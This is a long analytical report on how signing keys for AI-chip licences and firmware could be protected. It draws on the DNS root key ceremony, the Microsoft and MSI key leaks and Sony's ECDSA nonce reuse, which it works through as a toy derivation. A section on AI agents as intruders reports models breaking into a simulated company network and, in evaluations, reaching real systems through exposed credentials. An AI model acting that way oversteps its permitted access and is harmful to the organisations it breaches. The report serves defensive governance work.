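One proposal for making chips obey new rules is a licence that names a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor blocks the accelerator if it has run too long without a new licence, or if its firmware is older than the licence allows. Suppose an owner loads a three-month licence on 1 March that requires at least version 8, and the approvers release version 9 the next day. The owner can stay on version 8 until the end of May. The next licence requires version 9, so the owner must then update to keep using the accelerator.

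The licence length therefore limits the delay, as it does for a cut-off, provided owners cannot stockpile licences. With the 18-day licences from the firmware design, a security fix would reach every licensed chip within 18 days. Shorter licences mean more work for data centres, especially those that keep their chips off the internet. For these sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction, so licences can come in but nothing can leave.

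The chip also needs a trustworthy measure of time. If it counts clock cycles instead of using a secure clock, an owner can leave the chip idle and save the old licence for later. A three-month allowance of cycles could then outlast many updates.

The treaty study proposes putting the expiry date in the update itself. When the update expires, the chip locks until the owner installs a new one. If the approvers could not agree on the next version, every chip would stop. A state that had secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable everyone else's. The study would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version.

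If an extension needs only one signature, a state could agree to stricter rules in public, secretly extend the old version, and run it in a hidden data centre. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, any two could threaten the third with a shutdown. Attestation would expose chips still running the old version, unless their owner claimed to have lost them. The study also suggests keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, but leaves the details to future research.

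### The power of the licence signer

A minimum-version licence gives its signer considerable power, even if five parties must approve every update. The signer can stop a chip by requiring a version that does not exist, or let the chip's owner skip every later fix by requiring only a very old one.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme in which people affected by an AI agent vote on whether it may run. Supporters and opponents contribute units of a special currency, and each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each score (5 × 2)² = 100 and defeat one opponent who gives 36 units and scores 36. The result becomes a signed licence for a certain amount of computing. But the chip checks only the signature, so a key holder who dislikes the result can ignore it. Chandra and colleagues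 conclude that whoever holds the licence-signing key "is the governance authority", however carefully others have designed the vote. They suggest giving the key to a regulator or an escrow agent, or dividing it among the stakeholders' representatives.

In flexHEG, the update approvers can install a new licence-checking key, but a rogue licence signer can keep issuing licences that do not require that update. The approvers can override the signer only if the firmware also expires, as in the treaty study.

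That study also offers a way to limit the licence signer's power by having chips accept a licence from any one of several major states. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused. This protects owners well against a hostile government but poorly against key theft. With seven keys and the 5% risk per key used above, a thief would have a 30% chance of getting at least one, which would be enough to license every chip.

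### Minimum rules that nobody can revoke

Owners might still fear that the approvers will collude to misuse their power. The researcher David Dalrymple's original flexHEG concept addressed this by limiting the rules that later updates could set. For example, no update could make a chip report its owner's activities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, judges this most likely infeasible in early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a program to recognise one, and then write a permanent layer of firmware without mistakes. The people who set the rules might also decline to limit themselves.

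A more modest proposal is a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of rules that the chip returns to when its licence or firmware expires. These rules might allow any computation on a small group of chips, or certain approved programs on a group of any size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares the ruleset to a bill of rights. Disputes among the approvers would be less dangerous because a deadlock would no longer stop every chip. States might also accept k-of-n approval without a veto if they knew they could fall back on the baseline.

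The objection is that nobody could reliably repair a flawed baseline. If the chip misjudges how much data flows between groups, an owner could link many small groups into one large computer. An approved AI model might also turn out to be dangerous years later. Normally the authoriser could force a fix by refusing to renew licences, but the baseline exists so that chips can run without a licence. Petrie and Aarne point out that fixing a flaw in it would require the cooperation of the owners, including those who benefit from the flaw.

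Even a flawless baseline has to be set at the right level. Petrie and Aarne consider a baseline that reduces a chip's speed, and warn that a generous one weakens the rules while a tiny one protects nobody. At 1% of normal speed, the level in RAND's offline licensing design, 100,000 chips could still do roughly the work of 1,000. That may be tolerable, and a fixed speed limit is much simpler to get right than a test of how chips are connected. But it would do little for a company that owns only a dozen chips, which would be left with about an eighth of one chip's normal computing power.

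## The DNS root key: how a signing key is kept safe and usable

The figures for seven key holders were based on an assumed risk of theft or loss for each key. How far an organisation can reduce that risk depends on its buildings, equipment and routines. The best-documented example of these protections is the one for the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root key signs a short list of working keys, and those sign the root zone, the directory of who runs .com, .org, .de and every other ending. A resolver (a server that looks up names for users) can check signed answers from anywhere in the system if it has the root's public key, so every resolver that checks signatures depends on the root key.

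ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for the root key, which its IANA staff look after. Verisign, the company that runs .com, publishes the root zone and holds the working keys.

### Signing without releasing the key

IANA keeps the root key in hardware security modules (HSMs), which generate the private key internally. To get a signature, a computer sends data to an HSM, which computes the signature and returns only that. No command makes the HSM output the private key in readable form. An attacker who takes over a computer attached to an HSM can therefore sign only while the HSM is connected and active, whereas one who copied a key from an ordinary computer could sign anywhere and indefinitely, perhaps without anyone noticing.

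However, an HSM signs whatever its authorised users submit, including a list with a thief's key on it, so IANA also has to control who can activate the HSM and what they give it to sign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires a high certification level for the HSM's physical protection, and the credentials of three of seven "crypto officers" to activate it. The officers come from the internet's technical community and aren't allowed to work for ICANN or Verisign. Together they activate a single key, so a thief with a copy of that key wouldn't need any of the officers. In flexHEG, by contrast, each party signs separately.

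### A key ceremony, step by step

IANA has two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and each can do the whole job. Between ceremonies the HSMs sit in a safe, connected to nothing. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a signing takes at least nine people and goes roughly as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes. IANA prepares a script that everyone will follow.
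2. On the day, two members of staff open two safes, one with the HSMs and one with the officers' deposit boxes. Nobody may know the combinations of both.
3. Each officer opens a box, which takes the officer's own key and a second key held by the ceremony's administrator. Inside is a smartcard in a sealed, numbered bag.
4. The administrator starts the signing computer, and three officers' cards activate the HSM.
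5. The participants check that the request really came from Verisign. Either a Verisign representative known to them reads out the file's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, or the software verifies a link to the previous request.
6. The HSM signs. The administrator copies the signatures to portable media, and everything else goes back into the safes in newly sealed bags.

Outsiders can check much of this afterwards. IANA's page for *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held in El Segundo on 12 August, has the script with the participants' notes, footage from three audit cameras, the logs, and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. IANA also streamed the ceremony live.

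All the smartcards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the protection comes from the locks, the division of roles and the witnesses. These are best at preventing theft that goes unnoticed. Thieves who emptied both safes by force might be able to use the key, but they would leave obvious traces, and ICANN could start moving resolvers to a new key. The policy calls "undetected theft" of the key "completely unacceptable". An authoriser would have to worry about detected theft almost as much, because it may have no way of making chip owners switch to a new key.

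### An offline root key and an online working key

This elaborate routine is practical because IANA seldom needs the root key. IANA divides each quarter into nine slots of about ten days. At a single ceremony, the HSM signs a list of working keys for each of the nine slots. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap. Verisign publishes the lists in turn and uses its working key to sign the root zone every day (Wessels, 2025, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*).

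A thief with the working key could forge entries in the root zone, but resolvers would accept them only while the thief could also present a valid root signature on a list containing that key. The most recently published signature would expire within 21 days. Verisign also holds the signed lists for the rest of the quarter, and a thief who stole those too could continue for longer. To recover, IANA would hold a ceremony and use the root key to sign lists containing a new working key. Resolvers would need no changes, because the root key would stay the same.

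The two layers are less independent than they look. Verisign replaced its KeyperPLUS HSMs with a Thales product in July 2025 because the maker had ended support for them. IANA's policy also covers Keyper and Thales devices. If both organisations use the same model, one flaw could expose both layers, much as a shared HSM flaw would undermine five-of-seven approval.

The Update Framework, a specification that grew out of research by Justin Cappos and colleagues around 2010, gives software updates a similar structure. It divides the signing among four roles:

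| Role | What its key signs | Where the key usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all four roles | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes of the approved update files | Offline |
| Snapshot | A list of which signed files belong together | Often online |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Online |

The timestamp key is used most often and is the easiest to steal, so the framework gives it the least power. A thief with only that key can hide a new update for a while but cannot make a device install forged software. If a chipmaker used this design, an attacker who broke into its download server still could not replace the firmware.

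The framework's root role can require separate signatures from several people. To replace the root keys, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones must sign the new list of keys. A device that has been switched off for three years can download each list it missed and follow the chain to the current keys. DNS resolvers have no such chain, and one that is off during a change of root key may need someone to install the new key by hand.

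### Backups, a stuck safe and a pandemic

If IANA could not sign, the last list it signed would eventually expire. Resolvers that check signatures would then reject the entire root zone, and their users would lose access to practically every domain name. Losing the key could therefore do more immediate damage than having it stolen.

Each site stores two encrypted backups of the root key. The master key that decrypts them is kept inside the HSMs. In case every HSM is lost, seven further volunteers each hold a share of the master key, and any five of them can rebuild it. Under the 2022 procedure, they keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places and prove once a year that they still have them. IANA won't put a new root key into use until its backups have reached both sites. If the couriers lose track of a backup on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and discard it.

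Using an HSM takes three of seven officers, but rebuilding the master key takes five of seven key-share holders. The higher threshold seems sensible, because the officers' cards work only inside a guarded room, whereas the shares are scattered around the world.

The officers and shareholders have no contractual duty to attend. If each officer had an independent 10% chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three would attend about once in 5,700 ceremonies. This estimate doesn't cover interruptions unrelated to an individual officer's schedule, such as the two in 2020.

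The first was a broken lock, which kept staff from opening one of the safes in El Segundo on 11 February 2020, the day before a planned ceremony there. A locksmith drilled the safe open, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the ceremony on 16 February, four days late. The delay was harmless because IANA signs well ahead. Its rules require each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, and by the slot schedule the existing signatures would have lasted until about 11 April. IANA also had the second site. In a scheme with daily licences and a single vault, the same broken lock would have stopped every chip.

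The pandemic was harder to handle because it kept all the officers at home at once. On 7 April 2020, IANA changed its policy so it could sign further ahead in an emergency. On 23 April it signed for three quarters instead of one, enough to last until the end of March 2021. Officers mailed their deposit-box keys to ICANN staff, who used them while the officers watched online. IANA signed for three more quarters in February 2021 and did not need another ceremony until October.

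This arrangement kept the DNS running but somewhat weakened the separation of roles. ICANN's staff had everything needed to activate the HSM. The officers had agreed to hand over their keys, but on the day they could only watch and object.

Signing early also adds a risk, because someone who stole next year's signed lists and the matching working keys could forge root zone entries throughout that year. Signatures are not normally allowed to expire more than 180 days ahead, so IANA locks up any that exceed this limit and gives them to Verisign only once they come within it.

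### Two changes of key, eight years apart

ICANN has changed the root key only twice since it began signing in 2010. Each time the main difficulty was getting the new public key to resolvers that ICANN does not control. Many resolvers automatically start to trust a new key once it has appeared in the root zone, signed by the old key, for 30 days. The wait gives ICANN time to notice and respond if someone with a stolen key tries to introduce a key of their own.

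ICANN planned the first change of the root key for 11 October 2017. Shortly before that date, some resolvers were reporting that they trusted only the old key, and ICANN postponed the change. A post republished on CircleID as *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) supported the delay, noting that there was no urgent security reason to change the key. ICANN made the change on 11 October 2018. Its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, with far less trouble than would have led ICANN to return to the old key.

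The warning signs turned out to exaggerate the risk, and ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) more or less acknowledges this by calling the signals confusing. Waiting did little harm only because nobody had stolen the old key. After a theft, ICANN would have had to choose between cutting off resolvers that weren't ready and leaving everyone exposed.

The second change came later than intended. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the nominal life of a root key as five years, but the 2017 key signed for eight. ICANN blames the pandemic and then a move to new HSMs, for which it had to generate a new key. IANA had generated a replacement in April 2023, but abandoned it and generated the present key a year later. A key that leaves its HSM only in encrypted form is presumably hard to move to another maker's device, so the protection against copying also makes it harder for the owner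 to change supplier.

IANA added the new key to the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before using it. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it. At the August ceremony, IANA prepared signatures for going ahead, for waiting longer and for backing out.

The change went ahead on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures. One administrator reported that mail was stuck on servers running older versions of Ubuntu, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. Routers and old servers like these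 are easy to miss in a survey of resolvers that report their keys.

ICANN can still reverse the change. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key. After that, IANA aims to change keys about every three years and to publish each new key roughly two years before using it. If someone stole the active key during those two years, most resolvers would already trust its successor, and ICANN could switch quickly. Regular key changes should also reveal devices like the ASUS router while the old key is still safe.

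### What an authoriser could copy

No theft of the root key has become publicly known in the 16 years since it came into use. This record is encouraging but not conclusive for licence-signing keys, because thieves have less reason to steal the root key. To profit from it, a thief would also have to intercept other people's internet traffic and get past the encryption that protects most websites. A thief with a licence-signing key could start selling forged licences straight away.

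A licence authoriser would also have to sign far more often. Every resolver in the world uses the same signed list, so the root key is normally used to make only 36 such signatures a year. An authoriser supplying a million chips with 18-day licences would sign about 20 million licences a year.

The authoriser could still keep its key offline by signing licences in advance. Five 18-day licences would cover a chip for a quarter, so a million chips would need five million licences, plus spares for chips that lose power. An HSM that made 1,000 signatures a second would sign five million in about 83 minutes. A server with no signing key could then release the licences one at a time, and the authoriser could cut off a chip by withholding the rest. But the signing would be harder to check than a root key ceremony, where witnesses can compare one short request with a hash read over the phone. Nobody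 in the room could spot a thousand extra licences among five million, so an outside auditor would have to compare the whole file with a register of approved chips.

The authoriser cannot sign licences in advance if each one must contain a fresh nonce from the chip. It could instead copy the DNS more closely and have an offline root key approve an online working key that signs the licences.

| | Licences signed in advance | Online working key |
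|---|---|---|
| Can answer a nonce | No | Yes |
| What a break-in at the server yields | Stored licences for named chips | New licences for any chip, at least while the server is compromised |
| If the server fails | Another can release copies | Another needs a working key |
| What the chip needs | A record of used licences | A way to tell when a working key has expired |

The last entry for the online key is hard to apply to a chip. A resolver has a clock and an operator who wants it to reject expired signatures, but a chip may have no trustworthy clock and an owner who doesn't want expired signatures rejected. If the chip has protected memory for a counter, it could instead limit how many cycles it runs under each working key.

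An authoriser could also keep a standby key, as ICANN does, by building two public keys into every chip and storing the second private key at another site, in another maker's HSM. If it lost the first key or its HSM supplier withdrew, it could switch to the second. The standby would help much less after a theft, because a chip that missed the change of key would go on accepting the stolen one. A DNS resolver that misses a change stops working, so somebody soon fixes it.

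## Stolen and leaked signing keys at Microsoft and MSI

In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, and a ransom gang published signing keys belonging to the computer maker MSI. Microsoft ran the servers that checked the signatures, so it was able to make them reject the stolen key about a week after first hearing of the intrusion. MSI's keys matched public keys built into machines already sold, and on many of those machines no update can withdraw a key.

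### A seven-year-old key at Microsoft

When someone logs in to an online mailbox, Microsoft's identity service issues a token, a signed message that identifies the user to the mail server. A token works much like a compute licence, because the server accepts any token with a valid signature and anyone with the signing key can make valid tokens. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen key to forge tokens and enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, gives the fullest account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) and describes the group as affiliated with China. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails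 from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and meant to retire it in March 2021. It had automated key replacement for business accounts, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand. After a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021. It had no automatic warning about old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

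A consumer key should not have worked on government mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list, but it had not properly updated its token-checking software to distinguish between them. Because of this flaw, the stolen key gave access to practically any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. Microsoft believes the group attacked so few mailboxes because it was weighing what it could learn against the risk of detection. Licensed chips could have a similar flaw if an authoriser used one key for short test licences and another for full licences, but the firmware accepted either key for either kind of licence.

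The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 and 16 June, through an alarm its staff had built from a log that only customers who paid extra could access. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took about ten days to work out that someone was forging tokens. After Microsoft revoked the key, the attackers switched almost at once to phishing, which suggests the revocation worked. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so any new signature had to come from the attackers, and their failed attempts to use it helped Microsoft trace their activity.

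Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when it was made and a quantum computer that broke the cryptography. In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* said that the key had probably leaked after a program crashed in April 2021. In this account, a file recording the program's memory carried the key to a less protected network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's account. But Microsoft had not found a file containing the key. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 and did not correct the public account until March 2024.

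The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It considered an unexplained loss of a key far worse than an explained one, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that led to it. Microsoft also couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys. An authoriser in this position would have to decide whether to replace all its keys, without knowing whether the replacements would be any safer. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys, and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards.

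Microsoft has since rebuilt its key storage. In September 2024, it announced that a managed service of hardware security modules (HSMs) now generated, stored and automatically replaced its token-signing keys. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines, which use the processor to shield a program's memory from the rest of the computer. By its November 2025 progress report, Microsoft had also moved about 95% of the signing machines for business accounts, and had divided many types of key so that each key covers less. If the key leaked through a crash file, an HSM would probably have prevented it. Microsoft says only that the changes address the routes it suspects the group used.

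### Keys that MSI cannot withdraw

The Money Message gang, which broke into MSI, claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data and reportedly asked for $4 million, according to TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack*. MSI refused to pay, and the gang published the files. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) found firmware-signing keys for 57 products in the files, and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166 products. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, also drawing on Binarly's analysis, gives the second figure as 116, so one of the two numbers may be a typing error. These figures count models, so the number of individual computers must be far larger.

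Boot Guard is Intel's version of secure boot for ordinary computers. The maker of the computer generates a root key and, in the factory, burns the hash of its public half into one-way fuses. At each start-up, the computer goes through a chain of checks:

1. A small program signed by Intel reads the maker's root public key from the firmware and compares its hash with the fuses.
2. It uses the root key to check the maker's signature on a second public key.
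3. It uses the second key to check a signed description of the first block of firmware, including that block's hash.
4. It runs the block only if the hash matches.

The leak contained the private halves of both keys. If only the second key had leaked, MSI could have used the root key to approve a replacement. But MSI cannot change the hash in the fuses, so a computer already sold will reject any firmware that does not trace back to the leaked root key. This includes MSI's own security fixes, which the computer can't distinguish from firmware signed by a thief. Binarly says that revoking such a key can take years or be "impossible by design". Petrie's proposal to hardwire the authoriser's public key into the chip would have the same problem after a theft.

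MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its website, where Binarly found no malicious code in the firmware images. This was reasonable advice for people who want genuine firmware, but it would be useless for licensed chips, because their owners might seek out forged firmware.

MSI's keys leaked along with its source code, and the way the industry signs firmware makes such leaks likely. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel’s explanation of key usage in integrated firmware images* points out that Boot Guard's signing process was designed to read the private key from an ordinary file. A developer at Aaeon, an ASUS group company, had left private keys for unlocking debugging functions in a public code repository. Anyone who copies a key file has the key, whereas an HSM would at least have kept the key inside the device.

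The MSI leak also included a key for unlocking debugging functions, which Binarly matched to devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. This key may be a leftover from development that finished products should reject. Binarly also found that devices from both Intel and Supermicro used a Boot Guard key leaked from a Lenovo manufacturer in 2022. It suspected that Intel had supplied the key to several makers. Intel said in a statement on the MSI leak, quoted by Digital Trends, that computer makers generate these keys themselves. Binarly sells tools for scanning firmware and so benefits from alarm about it, but others can check whether the same key appears in two companies' products.

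### Expired certificates at Nvidia and test keys in shipped products

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. A code-signing certificate links a public key to a company's name and has an expiry date. Both stolen certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because of an exception for older drivers. Within days, criminals were using them to sign malware.

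Those certificates were for Windows software and could not sign firmware for Nvidia's chips. However, Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards, so at least one gang has already tried to get restricted chips unlocked by extorting their maker.

PKfail, a flaw that security researchers disclosed in 2024, resulted from carelessness rather than a break-in. The firmware supplier AMI had given computer makers sample firmware containing a test key, with a label warning them not to trust it. The makers were supposed to replace it with their own key, but they sold hundreds of products with test keys still in place. The private half of one test key had also appeared in a public code repository, protected by a four-character password. This key controls which other keys a computer's secure boot trusts, so anyone who had the private half could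 approve their own start-up software on computers that used it.

Unlike MSI's root key, the PKfail test keys sit in rewritable memory, so makers could replace them with an update. That helps a customer who wants the fix. In a licensed chip, that memory would need protection against the owner, who could otherwise put the test key back.

### Lists of revoked keys, and spare keys

A revocation list names the keys that a device must no longer accept. Microsoft had to revoke its key only on its own systems. A chipmaker has to get the list onto each chip, and the chip needs rollback protection so that the owner cannot restore an older list. The owner can still refuse to install the list, as with any other update.

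A chip with its keys in hardware could carry spares. For example, the maker might hardwire four public keys into every chip and give each key a fuse that disables it. This needs only four fuses, and the maker can abandon three keys and still have one left. But if any key could disable any other, a thief with the first key could disable the other three and lock the maker out. The start-up hardware should therefore let only a later key disable an earlier one. A thief with key 1 then can't disable keys 2 to 4, although the maker still can't force a hostile owner to accept the instruction that disables key 1.

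### Keys that cover fewer chips for less time

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, perhaps monthly, and giving customers separate keys where possible. Together, these measures limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, even if nobody detects the theft. Suppose an authoriser licenses a million chips, and a thief copies one key on its first day of use. The table shows how much unlicensed running time, in chip-years, the key could provide if nobody noticed.

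| | Key in use for seven years | Key in use for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One key for all chips | 7,000,000 | 82,000 |
| One key for every 2,000 chips | 14,000 | 164 |

The top left figure roughly matches Microsoft's arrangement, in which one key served everybody and was still valid after seven years. Either measure alone greatly reduces the loss, and batch keys reduce it more at these settings.

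The figures for 30-day keys assume that a chip stops accepting licences when the key that signed them expires. Otherwise, a thief could use the month to sign licences that last for years. The chip must also enforce the expiry date, which Windows failed to do with Nvidia's certificates. This requires a trustworthy clock or a limit on cycles under each key. Replacing keys frequently also carries risks. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys infrequently and still had a major outage linked to the process. A mistake by an authoriser could stop a million chips at once.

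Batch keys also need separate storage. MSI had different keys for different products, but one break-in exposed many of them. If an authoriser split 500 batch keys evenly among ten separate vaults, a thief who broke into one vault would get 50 keys and could open 100,000 chips, rather than the 2,000 that a single key opens. Storing each key in its own vault would be expensive, so the number of independent vaults matters more than the number of keys. Small batches still help if only one key is stolen, because inspectors might manage to visit 2,000 chips and replace or remove them, but would have no hope of doing so for a million.

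### Records that expose forged signatures

The Board also recommends recording every token when it is issued and rejecting any token that is not in the record. Google already does this for as many of its tokens as it can. Storm-0558's tokens would have failed this check even though their signatures were valid. An offline chip can't check the record, but before renewing its licence, the authoriser could ask for an attested list of the licences the chip has used. Any that the authoriser did not issue must be forged. An owner with plenty of forged licences wouldn't apply for renewal, but a sudden stop in applications is a reason to inspect the chip.

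The Board also describes a simpler method, in which genuine tokens contain a secret pattern that a forger may not know to copy. An authoriser that did the same with its licences could recognise a forgery if it bought one on the black market. A forger who studied enough genuine licences might find the pattern, so this works only as an additional way to detect forgeries.

A public log also lets outsiders check. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company, and used its systems to issue false certificates for Google's sites. Google responded by developing Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that the web now uses. A browser can refuse any website certificate that comes without proof that it was logged. Google and other companies can then search the logs for certificates they never requested.

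The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. Changing any entry would change this final hash, which the log's operator signs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a log of 20 million licences, about a year's supply for a million chips on 18-day licences, the proof needs at most 25 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes, which a chip could easily check. The entries could be hashes of licences, so that the public log would not reveal how many chips each company runs.

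If chips demand this proof, a thief with only the authoriser's key has to submit every forged licence to the log, where the authoriser can spot it. The log's operator can then refuse further entries signed with the stolen key. This effectively revokes the key without updating the chips, which none of the other remedies does. But the operator could also block honest owners by refusing genuine licences, and its own signing key becomes another target. Requiring proofs from any two of three independent logs would reduce both problems.

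Logging suits firmware even better, because a maker releases only a few versions a year and an unexpected one would stand out. The start-up hardware would have to check that the firmware had been logged, since a thief with the firmware key could remove the check if it were in the firmware itself.

### AI agents as intruders

An authoriser that answers requests from chips at any hour needs a signing service connected to a network. Companies already run such services for ordinary software. Microsoft, for example, has moved a licensing service from its own secure data centres to its Azure cloud, where managed HSMs protect the keys. An intruder who took over the server that sends requests to such an HSM could still request signatures from it.

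Breaking into company networks has recently become much cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The designers had reviewed the network's security and had not planted any way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. The median cost was $168.

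The conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute had disabled their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. A signing service should have people watching it, and they might well catch such an intruder, although Microsoft, with far more security staff than most authorisers could hire, learned of its own intrusion from a customer. Even if a real signing service cost 1,000 times as much to break into, or $168,000, unlocking nine chips would repay that at the hypothetical profit of $20,000 each.

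AI agents also make careless key storage more dangerous. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four leading companies reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September but exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An agent can search thousands of networks for private keys stored in ordinary files, as they were at MSI and Aaeon.

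An authoriser can limit what an intruder gets from an online service. A million chips on 18-day licences need about 55,600 licences a day. An intruder who added 1% to that number could keep 10,000 unapproved chips running. To catch this, the HSM could count its signatures and an auditor on a separate network could compare the count with the register of approved chips. A hard daily limit in the HSM would also help, but it has to leave room for replacement licences after power cuts.

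Requiring several signers helps less than one might expect if all of them are online. Suppose an AI agent has a 90% chance of breaking into each of seven signing services, independently of the others. The chance that it gets at least five is

21 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1 + 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.97.

The five-of-seven rule would then be slightly worse than a single key, which the agent would obtain 90% of the time. The rule works well only when each key is hard to steal. If three of the seven parties keep their keys offline, an agent that breaks into the other four is still one signature short. That arrangement is practical for firmware updates, which are rare, but not for licences that chips request at all hours.

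Even if the signing keys are offline, an agent that got into the computers where a maker builds its firmware could add a back door before anyone signs it, as could a dishonest insider. To guard against this, several approvers could each build the firmware from the same source code, on separate networks, and sign only if their hashes match. This would expose a change made on one build machine, but not a back door in the shared source code, which would give everyone the same hash.

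## Signatures forged without stealing a key: PlayStation 3 and AMD processors

An attacker can forge signatures without access to the vault that holds the signing key. Sony made its signatures for the PlayStation 3 incorrectly, so outsiders could compute the private keys from them. Outsiders could also write updates that AMD's processors accepted, without having AMD's private key, because the processors checked signatures incorrectly. Each flaw let attackers forge signatures for a whole product line without laboratory work on individual chips.

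### Two signatures with the same secret number

In *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk at a Berlin conference that December, the hackers bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) explained how their group, fail0verflow, had computed several of Sony's private keys. According to the BBC's *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*, a member of the group said that Sony usually kept such a key in a vault at its headquarters. The group could compute the keys because Sony had written its own signing software, which used a constant where the method requires a fresh random number.

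The method was ECDSA, in which a signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer picks a secret one-time number *t* and computes *r* from it by a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse. The signer then hashes the message to get a number *e*, and computes

*s* = (*e* + *r* × *sk*) / *t*,

where *sk* is the private key. The arithmetic is modular, which means that it keeps only remainders after division by a fixed prime number.

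Anyone with the signed message knows *e*, *r* and *s*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *t* and *sk*, so a single signature does not give the key away. A second signature with a fresh *t* adds an equation but also a third unknown. If the signer uses the same *t* again, however, there are two equations and still only two unknowns. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key and gives *t*, and *t* then gives the private key:

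*t* = (*e*₂ − *e*₁) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

*sk* = (*t* × *s*₁ − *e*₁) / *r*

A toy version modulo 23 shows the steps. Dividing by 5 means adding 23 until the number is a multiple of 5, and then dividing. The private key is 7, *r* is 11, and the signer uses *t* = 5 for both messages, whose hashes are 3 and 10.

- The first signature has *s*₁ = (3 + 11 × 7)/5 = 80/5 = 16.
- The second has *s*₂ = (10 + 11 × 7)/5 = 87/5. Since 87 + 23 = 110, this is 110/5 = 22.

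An outsider who sees only the hashes and the signatures can now work backwards:

- *t* = (10 − 3)/(22 − 16) = 7/6. Since 7 + 23 = 30, this is 30/6 = 5.
- *sk* = (5 × 16 − 3)/11 = 77/11 = 7.

Real keys are dozens of digits long, but a computer does these sums in an instant. The mistake is also easy to spot, because *r* depends only on *t* and so repeats whenever *t* does. In a newsgroup thread begun by Grieu (2011), one participant quoted a report that each of Sony's keys had its own fixed *t*, with no pattern among these values. Perhaps somebody generated each value at random once and stored it with the key.

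### Why the PlayStation 3 lasted four years

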